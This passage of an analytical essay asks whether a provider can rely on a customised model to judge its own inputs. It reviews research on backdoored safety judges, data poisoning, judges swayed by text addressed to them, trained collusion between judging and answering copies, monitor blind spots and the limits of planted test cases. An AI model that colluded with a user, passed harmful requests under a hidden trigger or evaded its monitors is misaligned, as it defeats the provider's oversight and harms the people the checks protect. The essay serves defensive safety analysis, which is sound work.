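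Self-review can also be too strict. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer in the test, but they rejected 35% of the correct answers, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but did improve accuracy. Self-review made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the other reviewer. In 15 of 18 cases where self-review wrongly rejected an answer, the model then gave the same correct answer again, so the mistake did little damage. An input filter has no such second step, so if it rejects a harmless request, it blocks the user.

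### When an input includes the model's own work

Self-attribution bias and the self-correction blind spot should matter little when a model checks a user's first request, because the request contains none of the model's own work and there are no rival answers to compare. NVIDIA's self-check procedure also places the request in a separate prompt, which is similar to the fresh context in which Khullar and colleagues' judges did best.

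An agent is different because each new input can include its earlier replies, the commands it has run and the results. Suppose the software company's support agent drafts an email containing a customer's password, and the same model is then prompted to decide whether to send it. If this happens in the same conversation, the model is judging its own earlier turn. Something similar might happen in an ordinary chat when the model judges a follow-up after answering one harmful request, although Khullar and colleagues did not test this.

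Earlier material can also contain planted instructions. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts, preferences and instructions in an agent's context and studied what happened when they stayed there. Examples include a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon and an order to always recommend Python. A response counted as contaminated if it adopted the planted content. In the self-reflection condition, the model had to check its response for planted preferences or instructions before giving it, with the planted material still in its context.

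| Model | Runs per condition | Contaminated without self-reflection | Contaminated with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 100% | 55% |

Wang describes self-reflection as harmful on Claude Sonnet 4, but the data do not establish this. The rise from 70% to 80% is a change from 14 contaminated runs out of 20 to 16. If self-reflection made no difference, randomly splitting the 40 runs, 30 of them contaminated, into two equal groups would produce a gap of at least two runs about 72% of the time. The improvement on Claude 3.5 Haiku could also be chance, since a gap that large would arise about 11% of the time. Only the improvement on Gemini 2.0 Flash is clearly larger than chance would explain, since a gap that large would arise about 0.1% of the time.

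These calculations treat the runs as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each condition repeated only four scenarios. The 75% result for GPT-4o mini has the same weakness. With the model's random sampling switched off, it may mean that three of the four scenarios nearly always contaminated the response and the other almost never did. Still, self-reflection did not completely remove the contamination on any of the four models, which gives a provider good reason not to rely on it while the planted material is in view.

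### Inputs that address the judge

Any input, including a user's first request, can contain text aimed at the judge. An attacker might add that a safety team has already approved the request, or tell the judge to answer "no" when asked whether to block it. The judge may follow this text instead of assessing it. If the text is in a private encoding, an outside filter that looks for such instructions may not be able to read it.

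Models can discover this tactic through training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained to write answers that a judge would score highly. Some answers contained phrases announcing the end of the text or file, apparently to make the judge think the material was over. Others redefined the user's instruction so that they fitted it and a competing answer might not. An attacker who can submit many requests and see which ones get through could search for similar tricks.

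An attacker could also falsely tell the judge that it has already found the request harmless. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers and sometimes told them that they had written the argument in an earlier session. That claim made them change their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average, and it had some effect on all seven. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) planted positions on moral questions and attributed them either to the model's own past judgement or to another AI. Older models committed to the planted position 31 to 74 percentage points more often when it was attributed to their own past judgement. In five newer models, the gap was 5 to 27 points. Neither experiment tested safety verdicts, so the effect on a self-check could be larger or smaller.

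One defence is to limit what the judge reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate judge that decides whether a coding agent may carry out certain actions. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the software removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps instructions hidden in web pages it has read from reaching the judge directly. Including the removed material made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

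The judge blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Hiding the agent's arguments does not prevent that mistake.

This defence is also less useful for screening requests. A judge can assess a command to delete files without reading the agent's reasons, but to screen a user's message it has to read the whole message, including any part written to influence the verdict.

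### What a fresh context repairs

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying an agent's action and the transcript into a new context before a judge reviews the action. This removes the cue that the model is rating its own earlier turn. In their code test, the AUROC in a new context was 0.99. The provider has to pay to process the material again but does not need a second model.

A fresh context also helps against planted instructions. In a separate experiment, Wang had eight models check responses in a new call that did not contain the planted material. Contamination fell for every model, and the total fell from 86 of 160 runs to 50, but almost a third of the runs were still contaminated.

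The benefit is less clear when the judge has to find ordinary mistakes. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The model found 27.1% of the errors in a fresh session and 28.3% in a single review within the conversation that had produced the material. The fresh session raised fewer false complaints, but its overall lead over the single review was too small to rule out chance. It clearly beat a second review in the same conversation. Song's software counted a finding only if it matched the location and wording of a planted error closely enough, so the true detection rates may be higher.

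Leaving out the conversation can also remove information the judge needs. A message like "now do the same for the second one" could be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before. Anthropic found that a judge that saw only commands, without the user's messages, blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A provider could remove the model's own work by giving the judge the user's earlier messages without the model's replies, but the judge would still see any instructions addressed to it in the user's messages.

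Starting a new conversation does not change the model's weights, so any learned error that led it to choose a wrong answer remains when it acts as judge. A different model might avoid that mistake, although models can share errors. If the customer's training has changed which requests the model treats as harmful, by accident or design, the change will affect its verdicts in every new conversation.

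## What ordinary customisation does to a model's judgement

Fine-tuning rewards a model only for matching the outputs in the customer's examples. If those examples are the software company's 500 answered tickets, the training objective doesn't measure how the model answers a question about making poison. But the same weights process both kinds of request, so an adjustment that improves the ticket replies may also change the model's response to the poison question, and nothing in the training objective would correct that change. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. It reports that models became easier to misuse after training on harmless datasets of maths problems, sentiment labels or code.

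A judge has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones internally, then express that distinction as a verdict the software can read. Harmless training could damage either ability. A clearer question or a different threshold might be enough if only the model's way of answering has changed, but rewording the question will not help if the model can no longer tell the two kinds of request apart.

### Three safety classifiers retrained on harmless data

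In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) retrained three models built to screen for harm: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 and the open-source WildGuard. They trained each on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then gave it 20 harmful prompts. Software sorted the replies by keyword into refusals, harmful answers and ambiguous replies that fitted neither.

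They also measured how well the classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts internally. The activations for one prompt at one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The separation score is

S = ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖ / (σ(harmful) + σ(harmless)),

where μ is the average position of a group and σ is the average distance of its points from that position. Suppose there is only one dimension, with two harmful prompts at 7 and 9 and two harmless ones at 1 and 5. The averages are 8 and 3 and the spreads are 1 and 2, so S = 5/3, or about 1.67. A higher score means that the groups are further apart relative to their spread.

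| Classifier | Refusals before training | Refusals after | Refusals with repair | Separation before training | Separation after | Separation with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Llama Guard | 5% | 15% | 25% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that training on harmless data can destroy a classifier's internal boundary between harmful and harmless inputs. They suggest that Granite Guardian was damaged most because it stores the distinction in only a few directions of its activations, which training can easily overwrite.

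### Lost distinction or changed answers

The refusal rates are poor evidence for that conclusion. Before any retraining, 18 of Llama Guard's 20 replies already counted as ambiguous. Llama Guard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", so searching its replies for refusals is a poor way to check whether it classified a prompt correctly. Alpaca also teaches a model to follow instructions, so a classifier trained on it might well stop answering in its usual format.

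WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one. If training had made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 4% of the time. Yet its separation score rose slightly, because the two groups became tighter as they moved closer together, so by the study's own measure WildGuard kept the distinction. In a second test, judged by Llama Guard, WildGuard's rate of harmful replies rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Like the refusal count, this rate measures how WildGuard replies to harmful requests, although it is meant to label them. Both tests used only harmful prompts, so they provide no false-alarm rate.

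Granite Guardian's result is more extreme but harder to interpret. All 20 replies became ambiguous, and the distance between its two groups fell from 12.19 to 0.00. The similarity between its old and new activations was also 0.00 on both of the study's measures. A model that had lost only its ability to recognise harm should still react differently to different prompts. The zeros suggest that it had stopped distinguishing prompts of any kind, or that something went wrong in the training run or the measurement. Repeating the run with other random seeds would help show which.

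Keyword scoring causes problems in other studies too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies. In 92% of these, the reply contained no recognised refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers were too incoherent for a reliable safety rating.

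Studies of the activations inside general chat models mostly find that customised models still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B's activations before and after harmless fine-tuning along two directions, one associated with recognising harm and the other with complying. Compliance rose considerably, while harm recognition changed only slightly. In plots of the activations, harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups, although the plots do not give an error rate.

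*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a harsher test. The researchers trained three models on 300 harmful requests paired with responses. Afterwards, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests on one benchmark, but new probes trained on their activations still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97. Lee and colleagues also found that the distinction survived harmful training, although a probe's old threshold often stopped working.

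These tests may make the distinction look more robust than it is. In Lee and colleagues' data, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of about 0.84, so much of the difference between the prompts was in their vocabulary. Models that had never received safety training also separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. A customised model may therefore still recognise a blunt request for a bomb but have lost the ability to judge whether a borderline request breaks the provider's rules.

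A model can also lose one skill related to harm and keep another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that general chat models use largely separate sets of weights to write harmful answers, refuse harmful requests, explain why a request is harmful and detect harm. Removing the weights for writing harmful answers left detection mostly intact. A customised model that no longer refuses a request might therefore still say, when asked, that the request should be blocked. However, some of the altered models refused even to classify a request until the researchers started the reply for them. A model checking its own inputs could likewise recognise harm but never give a verdict.

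The effect of a missing verdict depends on the software. The NVIDIA service described earlier blocks a message when it finds neither "yes" nor "no", so a model that no longer answered in that format would stop all of the software company's traffic, and the company would soon notice. If the software allowed every message without a clear "yes", harmful requests would get through, perhaps unnoticed for some time.

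### Protecting judgement during training

Hossain and colleagues' repair adds a penalty to the training objective. Before training, they run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them repeats, through the original classifier and find 32 directions in its activations that capture the difference between the groups. During training, they run the prompts again and penalise movement along those directions:

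total loss = task loss + λ × safety penalty.

The penalty is larger for movement along directions with stronger activations. The weight λ rises when the new task and the penalty push the model in opposite directions, and falls when they push it in similar directions.

With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, compared with 17 originally and none after ordinary training. If the ordinary training run was faulty, the comparison with it exaggerates the penalty's benefit. WildGuard's rate of harmful replies fell to 3.6%, below its original 9.2%, but its refusal rate recovered only to 20%, compared with 35% originally. The repaired WildGuard therefore did better than the original on one test and worse on the other.

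Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, apply a similar idea to general chat models. Their method leaves the base model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. It penalises only the part of each edit that lies along directions linked to refusal. An edit of 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units elsewhere would add 3² = 9 to the penalty, and the other 4 units would cost nothing. They compared this with ordinary LoRA training on harmless data, using three sets of harmful requests:

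| Model and training data | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | 54–61% | 93–95% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 61–66% | 95–96.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62–67% | 94.8–96% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 60.5–65.5% | 94.5–95.2% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

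The customer loses about two to four points of accuracy on the task. In a separate experiment, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of successful attacks from 41% to 7% and lowered a general usefulness score from 0.781 to 0.749. The provider can choose how much usefulness to give up for safety, though a customer paying for accuracy may prefer a lighter penalty.

Tian and colleagues' method, SafeHold, uses eight trusted safety prompts. At each training step, it keeps the model's choice of first word close to the original model's. It also trains the model on complete refusals, because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. In one test, a retrained model had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal for each of 32 harmful requests, but it produced harmful content for 22 of them. Switching from refusal to compliance matters less for a self-check that answers with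 a single word than for one that reasons before its verdict. When the training data were harmful, SafeHold reduced the attack success rate by an average of 72 percentage points, and the models wrongly refused only 2.73% of a set of harmless requests.

Providers can also act before customisation starts. Zhang and colleagues score each training example by how far it would push the model towards compliance, so that the provider can remove the worst. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be the riskiest, and many support tickets fit that description. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes the base model's safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage.

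An honest customer's data may contain harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues tested a defence that freezes the lower layers of the model during training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92% when 5% of the training examples were harmful, but fell to between 8% and 14% when 15% were. Freezing layers could protect a customer with a few harmful examples, but the provider would need to know roughly how many there were.

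Most of these methods aim to preserve refusal, but a model that refuses reliably may still give inaccurate verdicts. A provider that plans to use a self-check could include the self-check question in the protected training examples, with harmful and harmless messages whose correct verdicts it knows. It could then measure how accurate the model's verdicts are.

### A better test score with new gaps

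Customisation can also improve a judge on ordinary tests while making it easier to fool. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Foundation-Sec, a version specialised for computer security. Both models had to identify malicious scripts written in PowerShell, a language for controlling Windows computers. On a standard test, Foundation-Sec was right 100% of the time and Llama 95.3%. The improvement came from fewer false alarms.

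Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did. One rewrite replaced the command Invoke-WebRequest with its standard abbreviation, iwr. Another mixed capital and small letters, a difference PowerShell ignores.

| Type of rewrite | Scripts | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations and other direct changes | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Commands rebuilt while the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
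| Changes of letter case | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed all four scripts that used iwr. The model's components that normally detect malicious code still responded to these scripts, but later processing reversed their effect on the verdict. Telling the model to judge each script by its overall purpose fixed these misses, but increased misses from 5 to 12 among 43 of the scripts with altered letter case.

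Llama's perfect record may be partly due to a greater readiness to call scripts malicious, since it raised more false alarms on the standard test. The rewritten set contained no harmless scripts, so it could not measure false alarms. The misses came from a few techniques, each tested with only a handful of scripts, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Foundation-Sec also had far more specialised training than a typical customer's adapter would receive. Still, a high score on the standard test did not predict the misses.

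Comparing the specialised model with its base model gave some warning. Fetterman hid the command names in the original malicious scripts and measured how each model's confidence changed. Hiding Invoke-WebRequest made Llama less confident that a script was malicious, but made Foundation-Sec more confident. This pointed to a problem before anyone had tried the alias iwr. The test can help a provider decide what to test first, but it cannot show that a model is safe, because it did not flag Invoke-Expression, another command whose rewrites fooled Foundation-Sec.

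### Training a model to monitor

The customisations so far taught models other tasks or specialist knowledge. Training a model directly to spot misbehaviour might make it a better judge generally. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3 4B on 153,581 examples to decide whether another AI's work broke safety rules or followed misleading hints. The study left specification gaming, in which an AI exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task, out of the training and used it to test whether the training carried over.

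The share of cases the monitor missed fell from 59% to 0% on code that broke safety rules, which was in the training data. But it rose from 49% to 70% on specification gaming in code, which was not in the training data.

However, its false-alarm rate on the same gaming tasks fell from 35% to 7%. The test paired each bad solution with a good one, so the share of correct verdicts rose from 58% to 61.5%. The monitor mainly flagged fewer solutions, good and bad alike, and its ability to tell good from bad may even have improved slightly. The extra misses are still a loss for a provider that has to catch harm at a fixed threshold.

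A different training set moved the model in the opposite direction. After training only on answers that followed misleading hints, it missed 7% of the gaming in code but flagged 89% of the acceptable solutions. It was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A provider that checked only the detection rate would have thought this monitor was excellent.

### Expectations for an honest customer's model

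The CIFR benchmark described earlier provides the most direct evidence on self-checks, and its results are more encouraging than those for the three safety classifiers. Models with harmless customisations gave correct verdicts on their own inputs between 86% and 99.9% of the time. Those models had 70 billion weights, compared with 2 to 8 billion for the safety classifiers, and the benchmark scored their verdicts rather than counting refusals. A provider should therefore expect an honest customer's model to remain a usable judge in most cases, though it may be more lenient or stricter than the base model and may have gaps created by its training.

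The provider can look for these changes by running the self-check on the same labelled messages with the adapter off and then on. It should count misses, false alarms and unreadable answers separately, because each needs a different remedy. Unreadable answers may require a stricter answer format, while a general shift towards leniency may require a new threshold. If the model misses harm only when a message uses certain words or spellings, the provider needs more tests of such messages, and perhaps a second judge. The test should include the customer's own vocabulary, which an honest customer can supply.

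Twenty prompts are too few to test a customised judge. A judge that misses 14% of harmful requests would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. With 440 prompts, the number used in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a judge that misses only 0.7% would have about the same chance of catching them all. That study also repeated each training run with five random seeds, because the same data can produce models that behave differently. A provider therefore has to test the particular model it will deploy, and test again whenever the customer retrains it.

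Even a large test covers only the kinds of request its designers thought to include. An honest customer's training may accidentally leave a gap in the model's judgement that the test doesn't cover, and a hostile customer can create one deliberately.

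## How a hostile customiser could corrupt the judge

A hostile customer does not have to hope that training leaves a useful gap in the model's judgement. They can choose training examples that teach the model to misjudge the requests they plan to send. The argument against trusting a self-check has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The customer chooses the training data.
2. Training can change a model's verdicts as well as its answers.
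3. The customer who supplied the data also sends the later requests.
4. A verdict of "safe" may therefore be the verdict the customer trained the model to give.

An attacker with more control over the training data can corrupt the judge much more effectively. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrupted a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5. Before the attack, the judge never gave the attacker's answers the top score. When the attacker could choose only the text of some training examples, the judge gave their answers the top score about 1% of the time. This rose to 25% when the attacker could also choose the scores in those examples, and to 94% when they could also choose which examples to corrupt. A customer who uploads their own training file has all three kinds of control. An outsider who plants posts on a forum, hoping that a company will collect them, may control only the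 text.

A safety judge's verdicts are model outputs, so training can change them too. Tong and colleagues trained a small version of Llama Guard to pass unsafe items under a hidden condition, meaning when the input had a particular feature. The judge's accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 92.7%. Under the hidden condition, it passed 83% of unsafe items, up from 45% before the attack, so the attack accounts for 38 percentage points of its misses.

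Security researchers call this kind of behaviour a backdoor. According to a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Many attackers would struggle to get control of both, but a customer of a fine-tuning service has it from the start.

Suppose 1% of a customer's encoded requests are harmful. If an uncorrupted self-check detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, only about 0.05% of the requests it allows are harmful. If the customer has trained the model to pass every harmful request they send, the figure is about 1%, the same as if the provider had not checked.

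An "unsafe" verdict remains more trustworthy than a "safe" one, because a customer who wants harmful answers gains nothing by having their own requests blocked. Rules for combining judges can use this difference.

### Four ways to corrupt a judge

Sabotage means that a judge deliberately does its job badly. A customer could train a model to sabotage its judging in several ways, and these would produce very different results from one another in an ordinary test on messages with known verdicts.

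| Trained behaviour | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Result of an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to judge | No verdict | No verdict | Unreadable answers |
| Leniency towards everything | Allowed | Allowed | Low detection rate |
| Leniency under a hidden condition | Allowed only if the condition is present | Allowed | Normal scores |
| Floods of false alarms | Blocked | Often blocked | High false-alarm rate |

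When Halawi and colleagues proposed the self-check in 2024, they suggested that a customer might train a model to refuse any safety evaluation the provider requested. This would help the customer only if the provider's software allows messages that receive no clear verdict, or if the provider gets tired of the failures and turns the check off. The provider would see the refusals the first time it tested the judge.

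A hostile customer could train the judge to be lenient towards every request, which would immediately let them send any harmful request. This leniency would be easy to discover, because the judge would pass even a blunt request for bomb-making instructions. An overly lenient judge does not prove that the customer is hostile, since careless training can have the same effect.

Leniency is much harder to detect when it depends on a hidden condition. It benefits whoever knows the condition, either the customer or an outsider who poisoned an honest customer's data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights, each with hidden behaviours. They trained some to label harmful prompts "safe" when a hidden condition was present and "unsafe" otherwise. Across the collection, the hidden behaviours worked reliably, extended to harmful prompts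 outside the training data, and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

This is the clearest case of collusion, in which a judge recognises a harmful input but reports it as acceptable. A model that labels a prompt "unsafe" until the condition appears can evidently tell that the prompt is harmful. Once the condition appears, harmful requests get through, but the verdict alone is not enough to tell whether the model still recognises the harm or whether the condition stops it from assessing the prompt at all.

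Hughes and colleagues also searched for the hidden conditions, but no method found all of them. One method tried about 24,000 words and word pieces and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. It found the condition wherever the behaviour was strong, but the researchers had put the right answer on the list. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that audits can sometimes expose what a customised model was taught. However, a provider that sees only normal test scores may have no reason to order an audit.

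False alarms block the customer's own requests, but an outsider or a hostile customer could still gain from them. If a competitor poisoned the support tickets that the software company used for training, the judge might block the company's users until they gave up on the service. A hostile customer could gain indirectly. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider with too many false alarms may loosen its threshold and so let more harmful requests through. A flood of false alarms is easy to notice, since honest users complain when the service stops working. The cause may be less obvious, because a badly chosen threshold has the same effect.

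NIST classes an attack that stops people from using a system as an availability breakdown, and one that makes the system produce the results the attacker wants as an integrity violation. False alarms belong to the first class and hidden leniency to the second. People notice availability attacks almost by definition, so a provider that waits for complaints will hear about false alarms but not about hidden leniency.

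### Why collusion needs no messages

A provider might hope to prevent collusion by separating the copy of the model that judges requests from the copy that answers them. Two employees who want to cover up a theft have to agree on a story, so their employer can similarly keep them apart or read their messages.

This would not work, because the customer already coordinated the copies when they chose the training data. Both copies use the same weights, so that training shaped both. Both also receive the customer's request, and if it contains the hidden condition, the judging copy passes it and the answering copy complies.

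Trained collusion is stored in the weights, which are the same in every conversation, so neither running the copies on separate machines nor starting a new conversation for each verdict removes it. A new conversation does help against self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate its own actions too favourably, because that bias depends on what is in the conversation.

Switching off the adapter before asking for a verdict would remove any corruption it introduced, but it would also remove the understanding that makes a self-check attractive.

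The attack succeeds only when both copies behave as trained in response to the same request. If the judging copy passes 83% of the customer's harmful requests and the answering copy complies with 90% of those, the customer gets an answer about 75% of the time. Failed attempts may leave flagged messages in the provider's logs, so the attack carries some risk for the customer unless it is perfectly reliable.

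### Obstacles for the attacker

A customer could in principle corrupt a self-check, but it is less certain that they would succeed in practice. They may not know that the provider uses one or, if they do, how the provider words the question.

A careful attacker would expect a self-check, because researchers have discussed the idea publicly since 2024 and NVIDIA publishes sample prompts for ordinary self-checks. The attacker may not need to know the exact wording. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to excuse certain misbehaviour stayed lenient in question formats absent from their training, even with no signal from the copy that misbehaved. The models from Hughes and colleagues are weaker evidence for this, because they learned their false verdicts under one fixed instruction to classify messages.

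Keeping the wording secret is still worthwhile. The provider can write the question after training has finished and ask it in several unrelated ways. If the model labels the same request safe under one wording of the question and harmful under another, the provider has a reason to investigate. But the customer can see which of their requests receive an answer, so they can learn about the check by trial and error, at the risk of being caught.

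The attacker probably needs one set of training examples to teach the encoding and another to corrupt the verdicts. The provider might notice the second set, since a file of support tickets has no obvious reason to contain safety verdicts.

The attacker may need few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of different sizes from scratch and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250, on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data.

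The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated some of the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. This time the models learned to comply with harmful requests under a hidden condition. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, and adding clean data made little difference. A provider therefore cannot assume that a large, mostly harmless file is safe. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen examples has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad example if 1% of the file is bad, and about a 10% chance if 0.1% is bad.

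Scanning every example would avoid this sampling problem, but the scanner may still miss examples written in a private encoding. The numbers from Souly and colleagues come from attacks that made models produce gibberish or comply with harmful requests, so training a judge to give false verdicts could take more examples or fewer. In a closer comparison, from Tong and colleagues, a judge that scores answers gave the attacker's answers the top score 81% of the time after 1% of its training data was corrupted.

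The extra training may leave other traces. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their corrupted models had unusual scores on a test of truthfulness, and that prompts could more easily get models to break their safety rules, even when the hidden condition was absent. A provider could treat either change as a warning. But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, which means many of the warnings would be about honest customers.

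The earlier self-check experiments are more encouraging. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* and in the study by Halawi and colleagues, models trained to give harmful answers in private encodings still flagged most encoded harmful content when asked to judge it. Training a model to give harmful answers evidently does not make it falsely label them harmless. The self-check would probably catch a customer who had not planned for it.

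A customer who expects the self-check can train the verdicts directly, which neither of those studies tried. Tong et al. and Hughes et al. did train verdicts, and the verdicts changed, but their judges read plain language. None of the four studies tested the complete attack, in which a customer teaches a model both a private encoding and false verdicts on messages in that encoding. Nothing in the training procedure suggests that the combination would fail, but these experiments can't show how often it would succeed.

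The provider might also try to remove a corruption without first finding it. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of their corrupted score judge with those of another judge. The share of the attacker's answers that received top scores fell from 94% to zero, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. Training the corrupted judge further on clean data instead reduced the share to 6%.

These remedies are less attractive for a self-check. Averaging a customised model with its base model would halve the changes the customer's training made to the weights, which might weaken the model's ability to read the encoding as well as its tendency to give false verdicts. The provider would also have trouble confirming that the remedy had worked by retesting the judge, because the judge might have passed the same test while corrupt.

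### What planted test cases can prove

A planted test case is a message whose correct verdict the provider already knows. The provider can slip these cases in among real requests and count how many of the harmful test cases the judge misses.

Suppose the judge catches all n harmful cases. Its true miss rate, p, may still be above zero, because a judge that misses a few requests can get through a test by luck. If each case has the same independent chance of being missed, the probability of no misses is

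(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a test of n cases finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate p is the rate at which such a test would find no misses only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. With no misses in 300 cases, the provider can put the miss rate below about 1%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases with no misses.

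This is useful evidence against the more obvious kinds of sabotage. A judge that passes everything would miss all 300 cases, and one that refuses to judge would give no usable answers. Harmless test cases would expose a judge that raises many false alarms.

The 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, because the calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the harmful requests the judge will face. A hostile customer chooses the real requests, so they can break this assumption.

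Suppose a provider tests a customised model on 400 encoded harmful requests and it misses 20, or 5%. Allowing for chance, the provider concludes that the true miss rate is probably between 3% and 8%. But the customer has trained the model to pass any request that meets a hidden condition, which none of the 400 test requests met. The customer then sends 50 harmful requests that all meet the condition, and the model passes all 50, a miss rate of 100%.

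Both figures are correct. The overall miss rate is

m = (1 − q)a + qb,

where q is the share of harmful requests that contain the condition, a is the miss rate without it and b is the miss rate with it. Here a is 5% and b is 100%. In the test q was 0, so m was 5%. In use q is 1, so m is 100%. The test measured a accurately but contained no information about b.

More test cases of the same kind would not help much. If the condition occurs by chance in one test request in a million, a test with 300 requests has about a 0.03% chance of including it. The provider would need about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of including it. A single miss would also be easy to overlook, because this judge already misses 5% of requests.

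The provider could draw its test cases from the customer's real traffic, which is more likely to contain the condition. But it needs to know the correct verdict for each case, and it turned to a self-check because it could not read the messages. It could instead insert known harmful content into copies of real messages, which would keep some features of the surrounding text. If the messages use a private encoding, the provider may have to ask the customised model to encode the content, and so rely on the model it is testing. This method would also miss any condition that the customer has not used yet.

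*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications, then checks it on a sample of ordinary applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a hidden rule, so it can sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. The bank's sample does not reveal the rule because applications with such a change are so rare among ordinary ones.

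"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers a bank that hires a company to train a classifier. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The bank therefore couldn't feasibly detect the change by testing, however it chose its test cases. The paper concludes that anyone who relies on a classifier from an untrusted trainer must allow for the possibility that it contains a backdoor.

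The proof assumes an attacker with more control than a fine-tuning customer has. The hostile company trains the classifier and can tamper with the finished version or with the random numbers used to make it. A fine-tuning customer supplies data, while the provider runs the training and holds the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, judging by existing detection methods, a backdoor planted through data alone would probably leave traces in the model. Their result is therefore a warning that testing a model's verdicts can prove little, but it leaves open whether a provider could find the corruption by examining the model.

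### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have faced a similar problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack on a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing version to build the next one.

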